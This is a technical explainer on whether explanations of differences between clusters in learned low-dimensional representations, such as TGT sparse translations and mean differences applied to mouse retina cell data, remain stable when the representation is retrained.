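# Do explanations of differences between clusters survive retraining of the representation, and how can this be tested?

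## Representations, groups and what counts as retraining

Scientists who collect very large tables of measurements often begin by compressing them. A model turns each row, which may hold thousands of numbers, into a point with two or three coordinates, and rows with similar measurements tend to land near each other. An analyst who sees clusters in a plot of these points wants to know which of the original measurements distinguish them. Methods for explaining clusters usually produce a list of features with the direction and size of each difference. That list often depends on a trained model, and training involves chance, so training the model again may produce a different plot, different clusters and a different list. An explanation is stable under retraining if the retrained model leads to the same list.

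### From a table of cells to an explanation

*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) describes the workflow in three steps: learning a low-dimensional representation, identifying groups of points in it, and examining the differences between the groups. One of the paper's datasets comes from *Comprehensive Classification of Retinal Bipolar Neurons by Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (Shekhar, Lapan and colleagues, 2016), a study of bipolar cells in the mouse retina. These neurons pass signals from the eye's light receptors to the retina's output cells. The final table has 27,499 cells and 13,166 genes, and each entry records how strongly one cell expresses one gene.

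Nobody can read such a table by eye. *Interpretable generative deep learning* shows a table of only twenty genes in about 200 cells. An algorithm finds two rough groups of cells in it, but even at that size it is difficult to tell how the genes contribute to the split.

The analyst trains a model that maps each cell to a point in the plane. This mapping is a function *r* that takes the *d* feature values of a cell (here, its gene expression) and returns *m* coordinates, with *m* much smaller than *d*. **Representation** means both this function and the points it produces, and "embedding" is a common synonym. Some popular methods, including the standard forms of t-SNE and UMAP, don't learn a function. They adjust the positions of the points directly so that cells with similar features end up close together, which leaves no straightforward way to add a new cell, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and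 colleagues note in their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025). Some explanation methods need *r* because they alter a cell's features and check where the altered cell lands.

An **autoencoder** consists of two neural networks: an encoder that reduces a cell's features to a few numbers, and a decoder that estimates the original features from them. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to shrink the reconstruction error, the gap between the original values and the estimates. Because the encoder outputs only a few numbers, training favours encoders that preserve the information most useful for reconstructing the features. The analyst then keeps the encoder as *r*. In DCA, an autoencoder for cell data described in *A Comparison for Dimensionality Reduction Methods of Single-Cell RNA-seq Data*, the hidden layers have 64, 32 and 64 units, so 32 numbers represent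 each cell.

For the retina cells, Plumb and colleagues used scvis, a model that Ding, Condon and Shah introduced in *Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models* (2018). It is a variational autoencoder, so its encoder gives each cell a position and an estimate of that position's uncertainty. The encoder has layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and here it maps cells to two dimensions. An extra term in the training objective, taken from t-SNE, favours maps that keep similar cells close together. In their own work on these cells, Ding and colleagues first reduced the gene data to 100 coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

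Training scvis starts from random weights, processes the cells in batches of 512, and draws random numbers to represent uncertainty. The **seed** is the number that determines these random choices. Training again with the same seed, data and software should in principle reproduce the first result.

The cells form clumps on the resulting plot. A **group** is a set of data points that lie together in the representation and the analyst treats as one cluster. Plumb and colleagues defined their groups from the two-dimensional plot, and some software has a lasso tool for selecting points by hand. Analysts can instead use an algorithm, the best known of which is **k-means**. It requires the number of groups, *k*, in advance. It places *k* centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.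 The result can depend on where the centres started, and the algorithm will divide the points into *k* groups even if the data don't contain *k* clumps.

Shekhar and colleagues clustered the cells by their expression profiles, not by their positions on the plot. Their algorithm, which builds a network of similar cells and looks for densely linked communities, found 26 clusters, 14 of them bipolar cells. This approach is consistent with the advice of De Bodt and colleagues, who warn against any further computation on two-dimensional embeddings because the distortions of the plot carry over into the results. The same objection applies to groups that an analyst draws on the plot if the explanation is meant to describe the cells, but it is much weaker if the explanation is only meant to describe the model.

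A **group-difference explanation** describes, in terms of input features or named concepts, what distinguishes one group from another. For Group 3 and Group 17, two of the clumps in the retina plot, the explanation would identify the genes that separate them. The mean difference, which subtracts one group's average expression from the other's, is non-zero for many hundreds of genes. Transitive Global Translations (TGT), the algorithm of Plumb and colleagues, instead uses *r* to look for a shift in fewer genes that makes the model place Group 3 cells in Group 17.

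Biologists can sometimes check a cluster's candidate marker genes in tissue. Shekhar and colleagues picked 25 candidates for the rod bipolar cell cluster, stained retinas for them, and confirmed all 25. Retraining is appealing as a test mainly because it needs computing time but no laboratory.

### Four kinds of retraining

**Retraining** means fitting the representation again from a new starting point, on the same data or on changed data. The word covers several operations, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. Two other operations are easy to confuse with retraining, but they take less compute and leave the representation unchanged.

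| Operation | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Data, architecture, objective | Starting weights, order of the data, other random draws |
| New sample or subset | Architecture, objective, source of the data | Which points the model sees |
| Modified data | Architecture, objective, most or all of the original points | A known alteration, made on purpose |
| New design | Data | Architecture, objective or training settings |
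| Clustering rerun (not retraining) | Data, representation | Division into groups |
| Explanation rerun (not retraining) | Data, representation, groups | The run of the explanation method |

Using a new seed is the mildest of the four kinds of retraining. Ding and colleagues warn that the scvis map may differ between runs, because training can settle in any of several local optima. They ran the model ten times on 2,200 simulated points and got broadly similar maps. A new seed does not test PCA, because the data determine its solution, so perfect agreement across seeds would not be evidence in its favour.

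Retraining on a new sample adds variation from which data happened to be collected. When Shekhar and colleagues repeated their clustering on half of the cells, they obtained the same clusters, but with 18% of the cells some clusters merged. Their clustering pipeline had no neural network to retrain, but the same logic applies. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) raises the question of how discarding a non-random part of the training data affects learned features, which is closer to what happens when a laboratory never collects certain cells. If the new sample shares no points with the old one, the analyst also needs a common set of points to pass through both encoders so that the results can be compared.

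When analysts modify the data themselves, they know what has changed in it. Plumb and colleagues added an altered copy of one group to a dataset, then applied the old representation to the enlarged dataset and also trained a new representation on it. Only the second step is retraining. It changes both the data and the random choices made during training, so without a comparison run that changes only the seed, a shift in the explanation could come from either.

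A new design is the hardest test for an explanation. De Bodt and colleagues applied six embedding methods to the same cells from developing brain tissue. Two of the methods showed a continuous path that followed developmental time, while t-SNE and UMAP showed separate clusters. An explanation of the difference between two clusters has no counterpart on a map without clusters. Design changes can also be smaller, such as giving scvis three output dimensions instead of two, which Ding and colleagues tried on the retina cells. There are so many possible designs that some researchers study them in bulk. The seminar report *Low-Dimensional Embeddings of High-Dimensional Data* (Kobak, Hamprecht and colleagues, 2024) includes Corinna Coupette's summary of PRESTO, a framework that measures how far representations differ across combinations of method, settings and dataset. Plumb and colleagues expect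 TGT to give different explanations if retraining or another algorithm leads *r* to pick up different structure. They are right that this would not be a fault in TGT, which is meant to explain the *r* it receives, but it would still be a problem for an analyst who wants to know about cells.

Rerunning the clustering can change the groups even when the representation stays the same. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) gives an example from language models, in which k-means was run from 50 random starts on fixed features of 1,625 items. In 42 of the 50 runs, a separate set of 251 items from another model fell mainly into the same cluster as in the original analysis. This is good evidence about k-means on those features, but it doesn't show what would happen if the features came from a model that was then retrained.

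*Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) tests both reseeding the clustering and retraining the model, using neurons in the mouse visual cortex. With a single trained model, the groupings became very sensitive to the clustering seed as the number of clusters grew. When the clustering seed was fixed and the model was trained three times, the groupings agreed even less, at least beyond 25 clusters. A study that reseeds only its clustering may therefore overstate how well its groups would survive retraining.

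The explanation method can also give different results on the same representation. TGT picks pairs of groups at random while it searches, and Plumb and colleagues mention that one of their similarity scores includes this run-to-run variation. Anyone who wants to attribute a changed explanation to the representation should first run the method twice on the same *r*.

### Same groups, different explanation

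Two training runs can produce the same groups but different explanations of what separates them. **Membership stability** is agreement between runs on which data points belong together. **Explanation stability** is agreement on what separates two matched groups. Measuring either requires matching clusters across runs, because cluster numbering is arbitrary and Group 3 in one run may be Group 8 in the next. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) relabels the clusters to make the mismatch as small as possible.

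A toy dataset from Plumb and colleagues shows that an explanation can leave out a feature that differs between two groups. The dataset has 400 points and four features: x1 and x2 each take a value near 0 or near 1 at random, x3 is noise, and x4 is a copy of x1 with a small error. An autoencoder maps the points to the plane, where they form four groups, one for each combination of x1 and x2. For two groups that differ in x1 but not in x2, the explanation method TGT gave a shift of about −1.09 in x1 and none in x4.

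Suppose that a second training run with another seed produces an encoder that relies on x4 instead of x1. Because x4 copies x1 so closely, the same points fall into the same four groups, and membership stability is perfect. But changing x1 no longer moves a point on the map, so a sparse explanation has to change x4 instead. The plot doesn't show this. The swap matters because x1 produces the groups in this dataset, while x4 only follows x1.

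The mean difference would not have changed, because it depends only on the data and on group membership, not on the encoder. For this method, if the data and every group's membership stay the same, the explanation must too, so reporting that the explanation is stable adds nothing to reporting that membership is.

The opposite case arises if the second encoder ignores x2. The four groups then merge into two, each combining two original groups of about equal size. Membership stability is poor, but the two remaining groups still differ by about one unit in x1.

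Real cells offer a milder version. *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* pools 147,700 bipolar cells and arrives at 15 types that match the earlier annotation. The known marker genes kept their expression patterns, but the larger dataset also yielded markers more specific than the old ones, such as *Tafa4* for the type BC4. A list of the few best genes per type could thus change while the types stayed put. (The agreement on types is not wholly independent, either. The pool includes 19,800 cells from Shekhar and colleagues, and for two of the types more than 90% of the cells are theirs.)

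Cluster stability scores often measure only membership. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), for instance, evaluates dimension reduction by whether clusters recur in the reduced space and whether each observation keeps its nearest neighbours. It finds that the neighbours are rather unstable for most methods and datasets. Neither score uses the input features, so a high value would not show whether Group 3 and Group 17 still differ in the same genes.

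Plumb and colleagues compared the explanations themselves and found them generally similar after retraining, which they took as a strong indicator that TGT finds real patterns in the data. But the trainings shared most of their data and used the same kind of model. An explanation that returns after retraining could therefore reflect real differences between the cells, the way this kind of model treats this dataset, or both.

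## How a difference between groups is explained

### The mean difference

The simplest group-difference explanation is the **mean difference**:

x̄_target − x̄_initial

Here x̄ is the list of a group's average feature values. The explanation goes from the initial group to the target group. Plumb and colleagues call this explanation DBM, for "Difference Between the Mean", and use it as their baseline. It has one number per feature, and noise can make a number nonzero even if its feature is unrelated to the groups. This is one reason the list for Groups 3 and 17 of the retina cells contains hundreds of genes.

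An analyst can shorten the list by keeping the largest differences and setting the rest to zero. Plumb and colleagues kept the 250 largest, added them to the gene values of cells sampled from Group 3, and passed the altered cells through the encoder. Most of the cells landed outside Group 17, and together they covered little of it.

The cut fails because it ranks genes by how much they differ between the groups, while a cell's position on the map depends on how strongly the encoder responds to each gene. A gene with a large difference may barely move the cell, and hundreds of small differences can add up to a large move. If the encoder is linear, adding the uncut mean difference to every cell of the initial group moves that group's centre exactly onto the centre of the target group.

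Analysts can also run a statistical test on every gene and keep the genes that pass. Plumb and colleagues object that with so many features, a test strict enough to avoid false positives will miss real differences. They also object that neither the tests nor the mean difference uses the model that produced the groups. An analyst who wants to know what the encoder responds to does have to use it, but leaving it out removes one source of error for an analyst who wants to know about cells.

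### Sparse translations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would make a model treat it differently. Reijnaers, van de Pavert and colleagues (2021), who replicated the work on TGT in *[Re] Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that another €422.86 of monthly income would have secured the loan. Most counterfactual methods find a separate change for each input. Plumb and colleagues look for one change that works for a whole group, and they restrict it to a translation:

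t(x) = x + δ

Here x is the vector of a point's feature values, and δ is a single vector added to every x in the initial group. The aim is for *r* to place each x + δ among the target group. A **sparse translation** is a δ with few non-zero entries.

An obvious way to find δ would be to maximise the number of shifted points that land near the target group. But that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers a function fastest, has nothing to follow. Plumb and colleagues therefore replace the count with the squared distance from each shifted point to the nearest target point, and then with the squared distance to the target group's centre on the map, because the search for the nearest point also makes optimisation harder. Their final version shifts only the average point of the initial group and adds a penalty:

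loss(δ) = ||r(x̄_initial + δ) − r̄_target||² + λ||δ||₁

The first term is the squared distance on the map between the shifted average point and r̄_target, the average position of the target group. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in δ, multiplied by **λ**, a number that sets the penalty for changing features.

With a linear encoder, the best δ depends only on the group averages, so shifting the average point is as good as shifting every point. Because real encoders are not linear, the average of a group's features may not land at the centre of the group on the map, and a δ that moves the average point to the right place may fail for many individual points. Plumb and colleagues therefore evaluate the finished δ on individual points.

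The penalty produces short explanations because it uses absolute values. Suppose an encoder has a single output, equal to twice the first gene plus the second, and the target is 2 units away. Raising the first gene by 1 reaches the target with a penalty of λ. Raising the second gene by 2 also reaches it, but with a penalty of 2λ, and any mixture of the two has a penalty in between. The penalty is therefore smallest when only the first gene changes. A penalty on squared values would instead be smallest when the first gene rises by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, and with thousands of genes it would spread the change over almost all of them. If the encoder gave both genes equal weight, every split between them would have the same absolute-value penalty, so tiny differences in the encoder could determine which gene appears in the explanation.

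Plumb and colleagues took the penalty from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a long signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. If *r* is linear, so that r(x) = Ax for a matrix A with *m* rows and *d* columns, the first term is smallest when

Aδ = r̄_target − r̄_initial

This gives *m* equations for *d* unknowns. Because *m* is much smaller than *d*, infinitely many values of δ satisfy them, including the mean difference. Compressed sensing picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the analogy, δ is the signal and the gap between the two centres on the map is the measurement.

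The analogy justifies the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that δ is the true difference between the groups. Compressed sensing can recover a signal only if there are enough measurements for its number of non-zero entries, and a two-dimensional map gives just two numbers per pair of groups. On a linear map to the plane, changing two suitable features is always enough to get from one centre to another, even if the groups differ in a thousand genes. A short explanation therefore shows only that few changes are needed to move between the groups on the encoder's map.

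### Transitive Global Translations

Minimising this loss separately for every pair of groups can produce explanations that contradict each other. The shift from Group 1 to Group 2 might use one gene, and the shift back might use another. Plumb and colleagues require two kinds of consistency. **Symmetry** means that the shift from Group 2 to Group 1 is the shift from Group 1 to Group 2 with every sign reversed. **Transitivity** means that the shift from Group 1 to Group 2, added to the shift from Group 2 to Group 3, equals the shift from Group 1 to Group 3.

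TGT enforces both by expressing every shift relative to one reference group. It works as follows:

1. Take one group as the reference, Group 0. Give every other group *i* a basis translation δ_i, the shift from Group 0 to group *i*, and set all its entries to zero.
2. Draw two different groups, *i* and *j*, at random.
3. Compute the shift from *i* to *j* as δ_j − δ_i, counting δ_0 as zero.
4. Calculate the loss for this shift and the gradient of the loss.
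5. Move δ_j half a step against the gradient and δ_i half a step along it. If one of the two is the reference group, move only the other group's basis translation, by a whole step.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the basis translations settle.

Splitting the update in step 5 divides the correction between the basis translations that produced the error, and the shift between the two groups changes by one whole step in either case. For four groups, three basis translations determine all twelve shifts. The shifts are consistent because the middle group's translation cancels: (δ_j − δ_i) + (δ_k − δ_j) = δ_k − δ_i. Plumb and colleagues point out that the choice of reference group therefore does not affect the best possible solution.

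Step 4 requires a function *r* that accepts new points and has a gradient, as the scvis encoder does. Reijnaers and colleagues estimated the gradient numerically from small changes in the input, so their version only needs *r* to return outputs for new points. This let them run TGT on six other reduction methods.

The penalty favours short explanations but doesn't fix their length. After the search, Plumb and colleagues keep the *k* entries of each TGT explanation with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. They do the same for the mean difference. For TGT, they also choose the λ for each *k* that gives the highest correctness, which is the share of shifted points that land near the target group. If λ is too small, the shift is spread over many features and setting the smaller entries to zero removes a large part of it, while if λ is too large, the shift stops well short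 of the target. Because λ weighs feature changes against squared distances on the map, a value that suits one trained representation may not suit another with a different scale.

The cut can also undo some of the consistency. Suppose the shift from Group 0 to Group 1 is (1.0, 0.6) and the shift from Group 1 to Group 2 is (−0.8, 0.6). The shift from Group 0 to Group 2 is their sum, (0.2, 1.2). If an analyst keeps only the largest entry of each shift by absolute value, the two steps involve only the first feature, while the direct shift involves only the second. Symmetry survives the cut because reversing signs does not change which entries are largest.

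Another reason Plumb and colleagues chose the consistency constraints was to prevent explanations that resemble adversarial examples, which are small, noise-like alterations to an image that change a classifier's answer. Such an alteration is technically a counterfactual explanation, but people learn little from it. The constraints could plausibly help, since a shift that exploits a quirk of the encoder near one group may not work from another. But Plumb and colleagues didn't run TGT without the constraints to measure their effect.

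### Correctness and coverage

Plumb and colleagues evaluate a shift with two numbers. **Correctness** is the share of points in the initial group that land near the target group after the shift. More exactly, it is the share of initial points x for which some target point x′ satisfies

||r(x + δ) − r(x′)||² ≤ ε

**Coverage** is the share of points in the target group that have a shifted point near them, using the same definition of "near". Moving every initial point to a single spot inside the target group would give perfect correctness but poor coverage.

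The threshold ε applies to the squared distance, so two points count as near if they are at most √ε apart. Plumb and colleagues set ε by comparing each group with itself, without any shift, and raising ε until every group scores between 0.95 and 1. Taken literally, this rule doesn't work, because every point is at distance zero from itself and the score is 1 for any ε. A working version must exclude each point's match with itself or compare two samples from the same group.

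Reijnaers and colleagues found the values of ε in the code that accompanies the paper, but not in its text. They warn that a large ε can make almost any explanation look correct, so they limited ε to the range from 0 to 2 and rescaled the maps to spread the points out. They used the same ε for every reduction method on a given dataset. With ε at 1.50 on a dataset of Boston housing districts, the average self-comparison score was 0.99 for the variational autoencoder but 0.83 for locally linear embedding, which preserves the arrangement of each point's nearest neighbours. The same ε can therefore be a stricter test on one map than on another, so correctness scores from two maps are comparable only if the analyst has calibrated ε on both.

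A single translation moves a group without changing its shape, which limits both scores. Plumb and colleagues give the example of two round clouds of points with no compression, so that r(x) = x. If the clouds are equally wide, the mean difference moves one onto the other. If the initial cloud is narrower, its points all land inside the target but leave the edges empty, so correctness is good and coverage is poor. The reverse shift has good coverage and poor correctness. When the widths differ, no choice of δ makes both scores good. In experiments by Reijnaers and colleagues, the results also depended heavily on the shape and variance of the clusters, and were worse for highly non-linear reduction methods.

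The cloud example also shows that, with a linear encoder, the coverage of a shift equals the correctness of the reverse shift. The loss only rewards moving points to the target, but TGT draws pairs in both directions, so it indirectly accounts for coverage.

Plumb and colleagues compared TGT with the mean difference on the retina cells and on three small public datasets, averaging the scores over all pairs of groups. TGT did at least as well at every explanation length they tried, and usually better. On measurements of iris flowers, explanations with one feature worked almost as well as those with all four. Performance fell sharply below five features on the housing data and below three on the heart disease records. On the retina cells, TGT scored much higher than the mean difference with 250 genes, and its lead grew with fewer genes. For Group 3 and Group 17, its 250-gene explanation moved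 most cells into the right place.

This is good evidence that TGT describes the encoder better than a shortened mean difference does, but weaker evidence about the cells. TGT searches for changes that move points on this map, and Plumb and colleagues tuned λ for the highest correctness on it, while the mean difference had neither advantage. TGT's list could also miss an excellent marker gene that the encoder happened not to use.

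### An experiment with four variables

Plumb and colleagues used a toy dataset with a known answer to test whether TGT picks out the right features. Two features, x1 and x2, create four groups, and each has N(0, 0.2) noise. The feature x3 is pure noise, drawn from N(0, 0.5), and x4 is a copy of x1 with N(0, 0.05) noise added. Plumb and colleagues explained the differences between the groups with both TGT and the mean difference, without limiting the number of features.

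| Shift | Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 to Group 1 | TGT | −1.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | Mean difference | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.03 |
| Group 0 to Group 2 | TGT | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Mean difference | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Group 0 to Group 3 | TGT | −0.99 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Mean difference | −1.02 | 1.03 | −0.01 | −1.03 |

The mean difference and TGT both use x1 and x2 and make little use of x3, but only the mean difference uses x4. It changes x4 by about −1.03 whenever it changes x1, because the two features rise and fall together, while TGT's change to x4 is 0.00 throughout. The two sets of explanations were equally effective by correctness and coverage, so changing x4 was not needed to move points between groups on this map.

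TGT's values for x2 are 0.88 and 0.71, smaller than the true differences between the group averages, 0.97 and 1.03. The penalty is probably the cause, because it favors stopping slightly short of the target. The other shifts can be found by subtracting values in the table. From Group 1 to Group 3, TGT gives 0.10 for x1 and 0.70 for x2, although the groups differ only in x2. The 0.10 remains because the two estimates for x1 don't quite cancel.

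Plumb and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, a method that credits each feature with part of a classifier's output, relative to a baseline input. They trained a classifier to predict the groups from the representation and averaged the credits over pairs of points. The resulting explanation left out x3 but included x4 along with x1 and x2. Using the trained model is therefore not enough to exclude x4. When x4 is excluded, the sparsity penalty is probably the reason.

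Plumb and colleagues' claim that TGT correctly identified the causal structure of the data goes too far, because the autoencoder received a table of numbers with no information about which column came first. If they had generated x4 first and copied it to x1, the table would have looked nearly the same, and the loss could not have distinguished the two cases. TGT may have selected x1 only because this encoder happened to respond to it more strongly. The experiment better supports another of their conclusions, that a shorter explanation than the mean difference can exist and that TGT might be able to find it.

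### Scaled translations and rules

TGT moves every point by the same amount. In Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, the direction is common to all points but the distance varies:

x′ = x + kδ

GLOBE-CE explains classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans, by shifting inputs in a shared direction and scaling the shift for each input by the smallest *k* that achieves the desired result. A fixed shift would have to move every rejected applicant as far as the hardest case requires to get them all approved, whereas a scaled shift makes only a small change for an applicant who narrowly missed approval. Ley and colleagues sample many random shifts of equal size, keep the direction of the one that changes the most predictions, and then try a range of values of *k* for each input.

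They also extend translations to categories, which Plumb and colleagues do not handle. Adding numbers to a coded category and taking the largest result is equivalent to applying a set of if-then rules, and more rules take effect as *k* grows. In an example with German credit data, changing account status from one category to another alters the prediction for 33.5% of the applicants. Adding two more rules about account status raises this to 81.2%, and adding rules about telephone and employment raises it to 93.9%.

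Ley and colleagues criticise fixed translations like those of TGT because they target training data rather than the classifier's decision boundary, and so may fail. This objection is fair for loan decisions, where an applicant wants the smallest change that works, but it matters less for clusters. An analyst who wants to know how a typical Group 3 cell differs from a typical Group 17 cell has good reason to target the middle of Group 17, because a shift that barely crosses the border might leave out much of the difference. GLOBE-CE would also need a classifier to assign altered cells to groups, because a map alone makes no predictions.

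*Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) puts fixed and scaled shifts into a common notation and adds an intermediate form, in which each point uses one of several shared directions. The method finds these directions and assigns points to them at the same time. Plain translations can produce points unlike anything in the data. For example, a shifted cell might have a combination of gene values that no real cell has, and the encoder would still place it somewhere on the map. To address this, Furman and colleagues train a second model to estimate how common a combination of features is within the target class, and penalise shifts that lead to rare combinations.

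Other methods describe a cluster without moving any points. For the iris data, Plumb and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict a flower's species. The tree relied mainly on petal width, as did TGT's one-feature explanations of the groups. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) describes clusters directly with rules. One rule for a cluster in a census dataset is "age between 16 and 35, and education level between 4 and 13". This rule fits 92% of the people in the cluster, and 4% of the people it fits belong to other clusters. To find such rules, Cluster-Explorer divides each numeric feature into ranges in several ways. It then searches each cluster for combinations of ranges and categories that most of its points share, and discards those that also fit too many points from other clusters.

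In tests on 98 clusterings, Ofek scored explanations by how much of the cluster they fit, how few points outside it they fit, and how short they were. Cluster-Explorer averaged 0.84 out of 1, against 0.72 for the best competing method. In a study, 12 participants gave its rules an average rating of 5.92 out of 7, but gave only 1.7 to explanations that presented the data point closest to the cluster's average. This suggests that people find a full list of typical values hard to use, though the comparison was slightly uneven because participants were told how accurate each rule was, but not each data point. Unlike a mean difference, a typical member also doesn't compare two groups.

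"Coverage" means something different in each of these works. Plumb and colleagues use it for the share of the target group with a shifted point nearby. Ley and colleagues use it for the share of inputs whose prediction changes, which is closer to correctness. In Cluster-Explorer it is the share of a cluster's points that fit a rule.

*InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) chooses the clusters and their explanations together. The algorithm builds a tree of nested clusters from the positions on a map, then looks for a cut that gives clusters with informative descriptions. Each description is a few features whose distribution within the cluster differs strongly from that in the whole dataset. The score divides the information gained by a measure of complexity that grows with the number of features. On 2,500 mouse spleen cells with nine measured markers, InfoClus found six clusters. One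 had high CD19 and low CD3, and another had the reverse. Experts use the same two markers to separate B cells from T cells. Both InfoClus and Cluster-Explorer compare a cluster with more than one other group, so an analyst interested only in Group 3 and Group 17 would have to restrict the data to those two.

### What each explanation takes from the trained model

The methods differ in how much they depend on the model, which determines what retraining can reveal about them.

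| Explanation | Taken from the trained model | Taken from the data and group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Nothing except the labels, if they come from its map | Average features of both groups |
| TGT | Centre of the target group on the map, response to each feature, and the correctness scores used to choose λ | Average features of the initial group |
| GLOBE-CE | Predictions, which determine the direction and each *k* | The inputs to explain |
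| Shifts of Furman and colleagues | Predictions and their gradients, plus estimates from the second model | The inputs to explain |
| Cluster-Explorer | Nothing except the labels, if they come from its map | Feature ranges and categories common in each cluster |
| InfoClus | Positions on the map, which limit the possible clusters | Feature distributions, which decide among those clusters |

Retraining can change Cluster-Explorer's rules only by moving points between groups, as with the mean difference, but the rules may change more abruptly. Ofek required a rule to fit at least 80% of a cluster, so a rule that fits 81% could disappear after a few points change groups, while the averages would hardly move. With InfoClus, a new map can change both the number of clusters and their members, but once the clusters are fixed, the choice of features depends only on the data.

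TGT uses the encoder even when the labels are fixed. An analyst could keep the groups from the first training, retrain only *r*, and run TGT again on the same cells. The average features of Group 3 would not change, but the centre of Group 17 on the map, the effect of each gene and the best λ could all change.

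## Why an explanation can change when the data do not

TGT can list different genes after retraining, even for the same cells and groups, because the encoder's coordinates are partly arbitrary and training does not determine how the encoder behaves where there are no data. TGT's search also adds some variation. If an analyst redraws the groups on the new map, their membership can change too.

### Arbitrary coordinates

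If an autoencoder's encoder rotates the whole map by 90 degrees and its decoder begins by rotating it back, the reconstruction error stays the same. Training therefore doesn't favour one corner of the map over another for a given group, and the map's orientation can depend on the random seed.

This has no effect on a sparse translation. Suppose that retraining replaces *r* with

r′(x) = Qr(x) + b

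where Q is a rotation or reflection and b shifts the whole map. The centre of the target group moves in the same way, so the first term of TGT's loss becomes

||Qr(x̄_initial + δ) + b − (Qr̄_target + b)||² = ||r(x̄_initial + δ) − r̄_target||²

The two copies of b cancel, and Q preserves lengths. The penalty on δ does not involve the map, so every δ has the same loss as before, and the same δ is best. Correctness and coverage also stay the same because they depend only on distances.

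Scale does matter. If r′(x) = cr(x), all squared distances on the map grow by a factor of c², and the loss becomes

c²||r(x̄_initial + δ) − r̄_target||² + λ||δ||₁ = c²( ||r(x̄_initial + δ) − r̄_target||² + (λ/c²)||δ||₁ )

Multiplying a whole loss by c² doesn't change which explanation minimizes it. So with the same λ, the retrained encoder gives the explanation that the old encoder would have given with λ/c². The penalty therefore weakens as the map gets larger.

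As an example, take an encoder that returns x1 and x2 multiplied by c, and two groups that differ by 1.0 in x1 and by 0.3 in x2. The best shift in each feature falls short of the true difference by λ/(2c²), or is zero if the difference is smaller than that. With λ set to 0.4, the results are:

| Size of the map | λ that would have the same effect on the original map | Shift in x1 | Shift in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
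| Half | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Original | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

On the half-size map, x2 disappears from the explanation even though the groups are the same. An analyst can prevent this by choosing λ separately for each trained encoder and recalibrating ε, which must also be scaled by c². The problem is probably milder for a variational autoencoder such as scvis, because its training pulls the points towards a fixed distribution, which limits the size of the map.

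Retraining might also stretch the map more in one direction than in another, which changes the balance between the two terms of the loss and which points count as near. But a δ that moved the average point exactly onto the target centre before the stretch still does so afterwards. When λ is close to zero, TGT in effect looks for the smallest total change among the shifts that hit the centre, so its ideal answer stays the same under any linear stretch that doesn't flatten the map.

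### Features that carry the same information

In the four-variable dataset of Plumb and colleagues, x4 is a near copy of x1. Consider two groups that differ by 1 in both features and, for simplicity, a map with a single coordinate. Suppose that two seeds lead to these encoders:

r_A(x) = 0.7x1 + 0.3x4

r_B(x) = 0.3x1 + 0.7x4

Because x4 is almost equal to x1 in the data, both encoders return roughly x1. Their outputs differ by 0.4(x1 − x4), which is 0.02 if the copying error is 0.05, while the groups are 1 apart. The two maps would look the same to an analyst.

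With λ close to zero, the sparse translation for encoder A raises x1 by 1.43, since 0.7 × 1.43 = 1. Raising x4 alone would require an increase of 3.33, which has a larger penalty. Encoder B reverses the roles of x1 and x4, so its explanation raises x4 by 1.43. The table shows how much of the distance between the groups each shift covers.

| Shift | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 in x1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
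| 1.43 in x4 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 1 in both (mean difference) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In B, the explanation from A moves a point less than halfway to the target group. It raises x1 without changing x4, which produces a point unlike any in the data, so training did not constrain either encoder's output there. The mean difference changes x1 and x4 together, as they change in the data, so it keeps the point where training constrained both encoders.

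Gradient descent can preserve a difference of this kind from the random starting weights. Suppose x4 copied x1 exactly and training pushed the encoder's output towards x1. Because the two features would always have the same value, each training example would change both weights by the same amount, and the gap between the weights would stay the same. Starting weights of 0.4 and 0 would end at 0.7 and 0.3, while 0 and 0.4 would end at 0.3 and 0.7. Training a real network is less simple. A small copying error gives training some information to separate the features, and a penalty on large weights would pull both weights towards 0.5. Even at exactly equal weights, shifting either feature would work equally well, so the choice would still be arbitrary.

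Expression data often contain genes that rise and fall together, so explanations of the retina cells are vulnerable to this problem. If ten genes carry nearly the same information, a sparse explanation might include one of them after the first training and another after the second. The explanation can therefore change even when both trainings capture the same structure, as A and B do.

### Groups that split, merge or lose points

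In the same dataset, Group 0 has x1 near 1 and x2 near 0. Groups 1 and 3 both have x1 near 0, but x2 is near 0 in Group 1 and near 1 in Group 3. Suppose a retrained encoder places Groups 1 and 3 so close together that the analyst treats them as one. If they are equally large, the mean difference from Group 0 to the merged group is about −1 in x1 and 0.5 in x2, although hardly any point in the merged group has an x2 near 0.5. If only a fifth of the merged group's points came from Group 3, the x2 difference would be about 0.2, so it mostly reflects the proportion of points from each original group.

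TGT would probably leave out x2. If the groups merged because the new encoder ignores x2, changing x2 no longer moves a point on the map, so the penalty removes x2 from the explanation. After the same merger, one method can therefore report half a difference in x2 and the other none.

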